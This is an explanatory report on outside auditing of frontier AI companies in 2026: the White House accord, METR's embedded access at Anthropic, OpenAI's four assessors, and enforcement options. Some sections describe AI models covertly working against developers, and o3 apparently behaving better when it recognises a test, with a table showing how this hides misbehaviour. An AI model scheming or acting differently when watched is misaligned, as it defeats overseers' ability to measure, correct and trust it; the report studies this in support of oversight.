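In September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. At the end of the month, six companies signed a broader commitment at the White House to have outsiders check their safety controls. By December, Anthropic had given one group most of the promised access, while OpenAI had offered four groups narrower access. Both companies chose their own evaluators and could keep confidential material out of the published findings.

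### What six companies signed at the White House

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document on 29 September. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and news reports use either half. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

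- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

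The document leaves most of the practical details to the companies. It names no auditors, sets no technical standards for them and assigns no agency to supervise them. A company can hire any auditor, and the auditor needs no government license, according to Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. None of the four layers covers who pays the auditor or requires anyone to publish the findings. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

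The auditor's task is also limited to checking whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a swimming pool planned to have one lifeguard for 500 swimmers, an auditor could confirm that the lifeguard was on duty all day and give the pool a good report, although one lifeguard is far too few.

On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum internal standards for their controls and "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor who starts on time may therefore spend the first month without minimum standards to check against. The White House called the standards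 "internal", which suggests each company will write its own.

### Testing a model, checking a company and judging its rules

Outside assessors of AI companies can test a model for dangerous behavior, check whether the company followed its safety plan, or judge whether the plan would keep the risks low. A good result on one of these is little evidence about the others. The same is true when a health inspector visits a restaurant. The soup may be free of bacteria today even though nobody has cleaned for a week, and the cooks may faithfully follow a bad cleaning plan.

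| Job | Question | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | The model, preferably without its filters, and time to experiment |
| Check the company's conduct | Did the company do what its own framework requires? | Internal records, dates of decisions and interviews with staff |
| Judge the framework | If the company follows its framework, will the risk be acceptably low? | The framework, evidence about the risks and a standard to compare it with |

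Most outside work before 2026 was model testing. Settling the disputes about OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds meant checking what the company had done, when it had done it, and what its framework required. SaferAI's grades are an example of the third job, assessing safety frameworks, which outsiders can partly do from public documents.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help readers compare audits, since a company can call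 both a two-week test and a year-long investigation an "independent assessment".

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which has since become one of OpenAI's assessors, explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Until recently, outsiders often received a model only shortly before its public release. By then the developer may have been using it internally for a long time, and it could already have done harm there. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo argues that a test of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the break-in supports its point, since one of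 the two models involved was unreleased.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Not seeing the architecture could limit some checks, such as calculating training compute, which requires the model's number of parameters.

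Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions of particular details, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted details. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

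Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Under that tier's rules, Anthropic could in principle stop SecureBio from publishing an unfavorable review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

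### A finding that the public can't check

In an earlier project with this kind of access, a small METR team spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company treats this project as separate from the embedded evaluators' work. The team interviewed about 15 people and examined test scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

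METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in the public version, and gave a central estimate of just under 2 in the private one. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Someone with only the public version could not have known about this doubt.

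But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR for much of the argument. The agreement allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

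Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is a real difficulty for audits of AI research, because evidence of what speeds up the research can also show others how to do the same. It also suited Anthropic, which had competitors and was about to sell shares. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's conclusions without making the evidence public, much as the backcheckers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

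Better access did not produce a precise measurement either. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of abilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2, close to the middle of that interval. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The choice of method therefore mattered at least as much as random error.

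In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it only plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. After reading the later report, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

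### OpenAI's four assessors

On 22 September OpenAI published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow. One was that a company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security flaw that hackers could exploit. For other findings, the delay mainly lets the company announce a solution along with the problem.

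OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms in detail.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can speak to freely |
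| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only one training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misalignment | Can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment is the most clearly defined. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends trying to confirm or disprove a developer's specific claims in this way. Readers will then know what to look for in the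 final report.

The claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use is much easier to disprove than to confirm, because a single clear case would disprove it. If Apollo checks 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempts, it can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% level, since at that rate the chance of finding none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A million sessions could still include up to 1,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that Apollo recognizes every attempt it sees and that nobody else influences which sessions it checks. OpenAI has promised access to "selected" models and records, so how it selects them matters.

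Several researchers objected that these terms fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

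The critics are right about the promise, since few employees have to work without the company's messaging system and get permission to talk to most of their colleagues. OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was less extensive than METR had proposed. But the assessments could still find important problems, because METR can choose its own priorities within the training run and Transluce may discover gaps in tests that OpenAI's other safety arguments depend on.

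According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor with that job could have asked for the records showing when OpenAI first suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the program to its White House commitments. That link is plausible because several of the assessments cover monitoring and safeguards, but the program doesn't cover everything OpenAI promised in September.

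### What evaluators depend on

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely avoids financial dependence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, including for research and engineering.

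Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Its software helps developers examine and improve their models, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. thezvi thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. That may be useful to OpenAI, but a firm that helps a client fix its training runs is poorly placed to certify them.

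An evaluator that refuses payment can still have reasons to be lenient. In Gujarat, auditors who reported violations risked losing a client, and an unpaid evaluator that embarrasses an AI company may lose its access. METR needs that access to do its work. So far, it has published unwelcome conclusions, including that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. But the public can't see which investigations a company refused, or which questions an evaluator decided not to ask.

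Evaluators also have few staff for the amount of material they must review. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face break-in on site. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had two days at first and later returned twice, for six days in total, or at most 18 working days between them. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent organization has sued OpenAI, but here it relies on the investigators' own account of their limits.

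In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the break-in. The stated reason, according to thezvi, was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised employee-like access. All three argue that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

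People who have lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly, but these three also know better than most outsiders what an assessor would need to see. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking to assessors. OpenAI's rules add to the difficulty, because if an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined, but not the unconfirmed information itself.

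METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. This would protect employees better, though the company could still trace a detail to its source if only a few people knew it.

### When a model recognizes the test

Even an honest evaluator with complete access may get misleading results if the model behaves better during tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

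The error can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it classifies as normal use, but in only 0.1% of those it classifies as possible tests. Suppose also that it never classifies normal use as a possible test.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Misbehavior measured in tests | Misbehavior in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 5% |
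| 99% | 0.15% | 5% |

From the first row to the last, the measured rate falls by 97%, although the model is just as dangerous in use. This is bias rather than random error, so more tests of the same kind would not help. An evaluator could correct for it by estimating how often the model identifies a prompt as a likely test, but the model's written output doesn't always show this.

Researchers found Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring its cars on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to study records of normal use. Only the developer has these records, so embedded evaluators can do a check that outsiders with a copy of the model can't. Apollo plans to study OpenAI's records of internal use. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, so it also has to rely mostly on internal use, but a model may behave differently with the public than with researchers.

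Evaluators can also make tests more realistic or examine a model's internal calculations for signs that it detects a test. Neither method guarantees a correct result. If a model misbehaves only in rare situations, a test may never create one of them, even if the model doesn't detect the test.

### Who could enforce the promises

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against companies that deceive the public. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, points out that a company could face such action if it publicly promises an audit and then breaks the promise. A case is easiest to bring when the promise is definite. The FTC could readily show that a company had hired no auditor by the agreed date, but would find it much harder to prove that internal controls weren't "robust". It is uncertain whether the government would use this power. When Trump listed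 the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

California sued OpenAI under state law in November, and its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Two legal organizations have also filed a class action alleging that the break-in violated California's computer crime law. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents that it would not show a voluntary auditor, but they usually begin after something has gone wrong, and courts take a long time to decide them.

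Other rules would require outside assessment or reward companies for it. An Illinois law will require audits from 2028. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers and giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification. If they could choose among several certifiers, they would also have a reason to look for the most lenient one, unless the state regularly repeated some of the certifiers' checks.

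In Europe, companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate any model that poses systemic risk. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it could become an excuse if a company offers terms that good evaluators won't accept. The requirement mostly covers testing models, and checking a company's conduct remains largely the job of the AI Office, which has a small staff.

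### Flexible promises or public standards

The Cato Institute argues for keeping these arrangements voluntary. It says AI changes so quickly that a detailed law could soon require the wrong tests, and that licensing auditors could keep capable new firms out of the market. Companies that choose their own auditors can adapt, and a record of past audits would help courts distinguish an honest mistake from recklessness. The companies' own frameworks support part of this argument. Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its threshold for AI research, and a law containing the 2024 definition would already look outdated.

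Cato also identifies gaps in the Joint Commitment. It would not bind a new developer that never signed it, and smaller companies had no part in writing it. The text doesn't specify who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, or what penalties a bad one could bring. Cato worries that this vagueness gives the government too much freedom to punish companies. The vagueness also makes it easy for a lenient government to do nothing.

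A public standard would fill some of these gaps by giving every auditor the same criteria. It could also set minimum terms for access, interviews and publication, so that a company couldn't offer each evaluator a different deal. Avani Desai, who heads a firm that sells AI assurance, asks who checks the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm could profit from formal requirements, but the backchecks in Gujarat show that her question is worth asking.

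A law can leave the technical details of a standard to a separate body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI has also called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents (*Building standards for the next phase of AI*). Such a body could update its tests faster than a legislature could. Its independence would depend on whether the companies it tests pay for it, choose its leaders and decide what it may publish.
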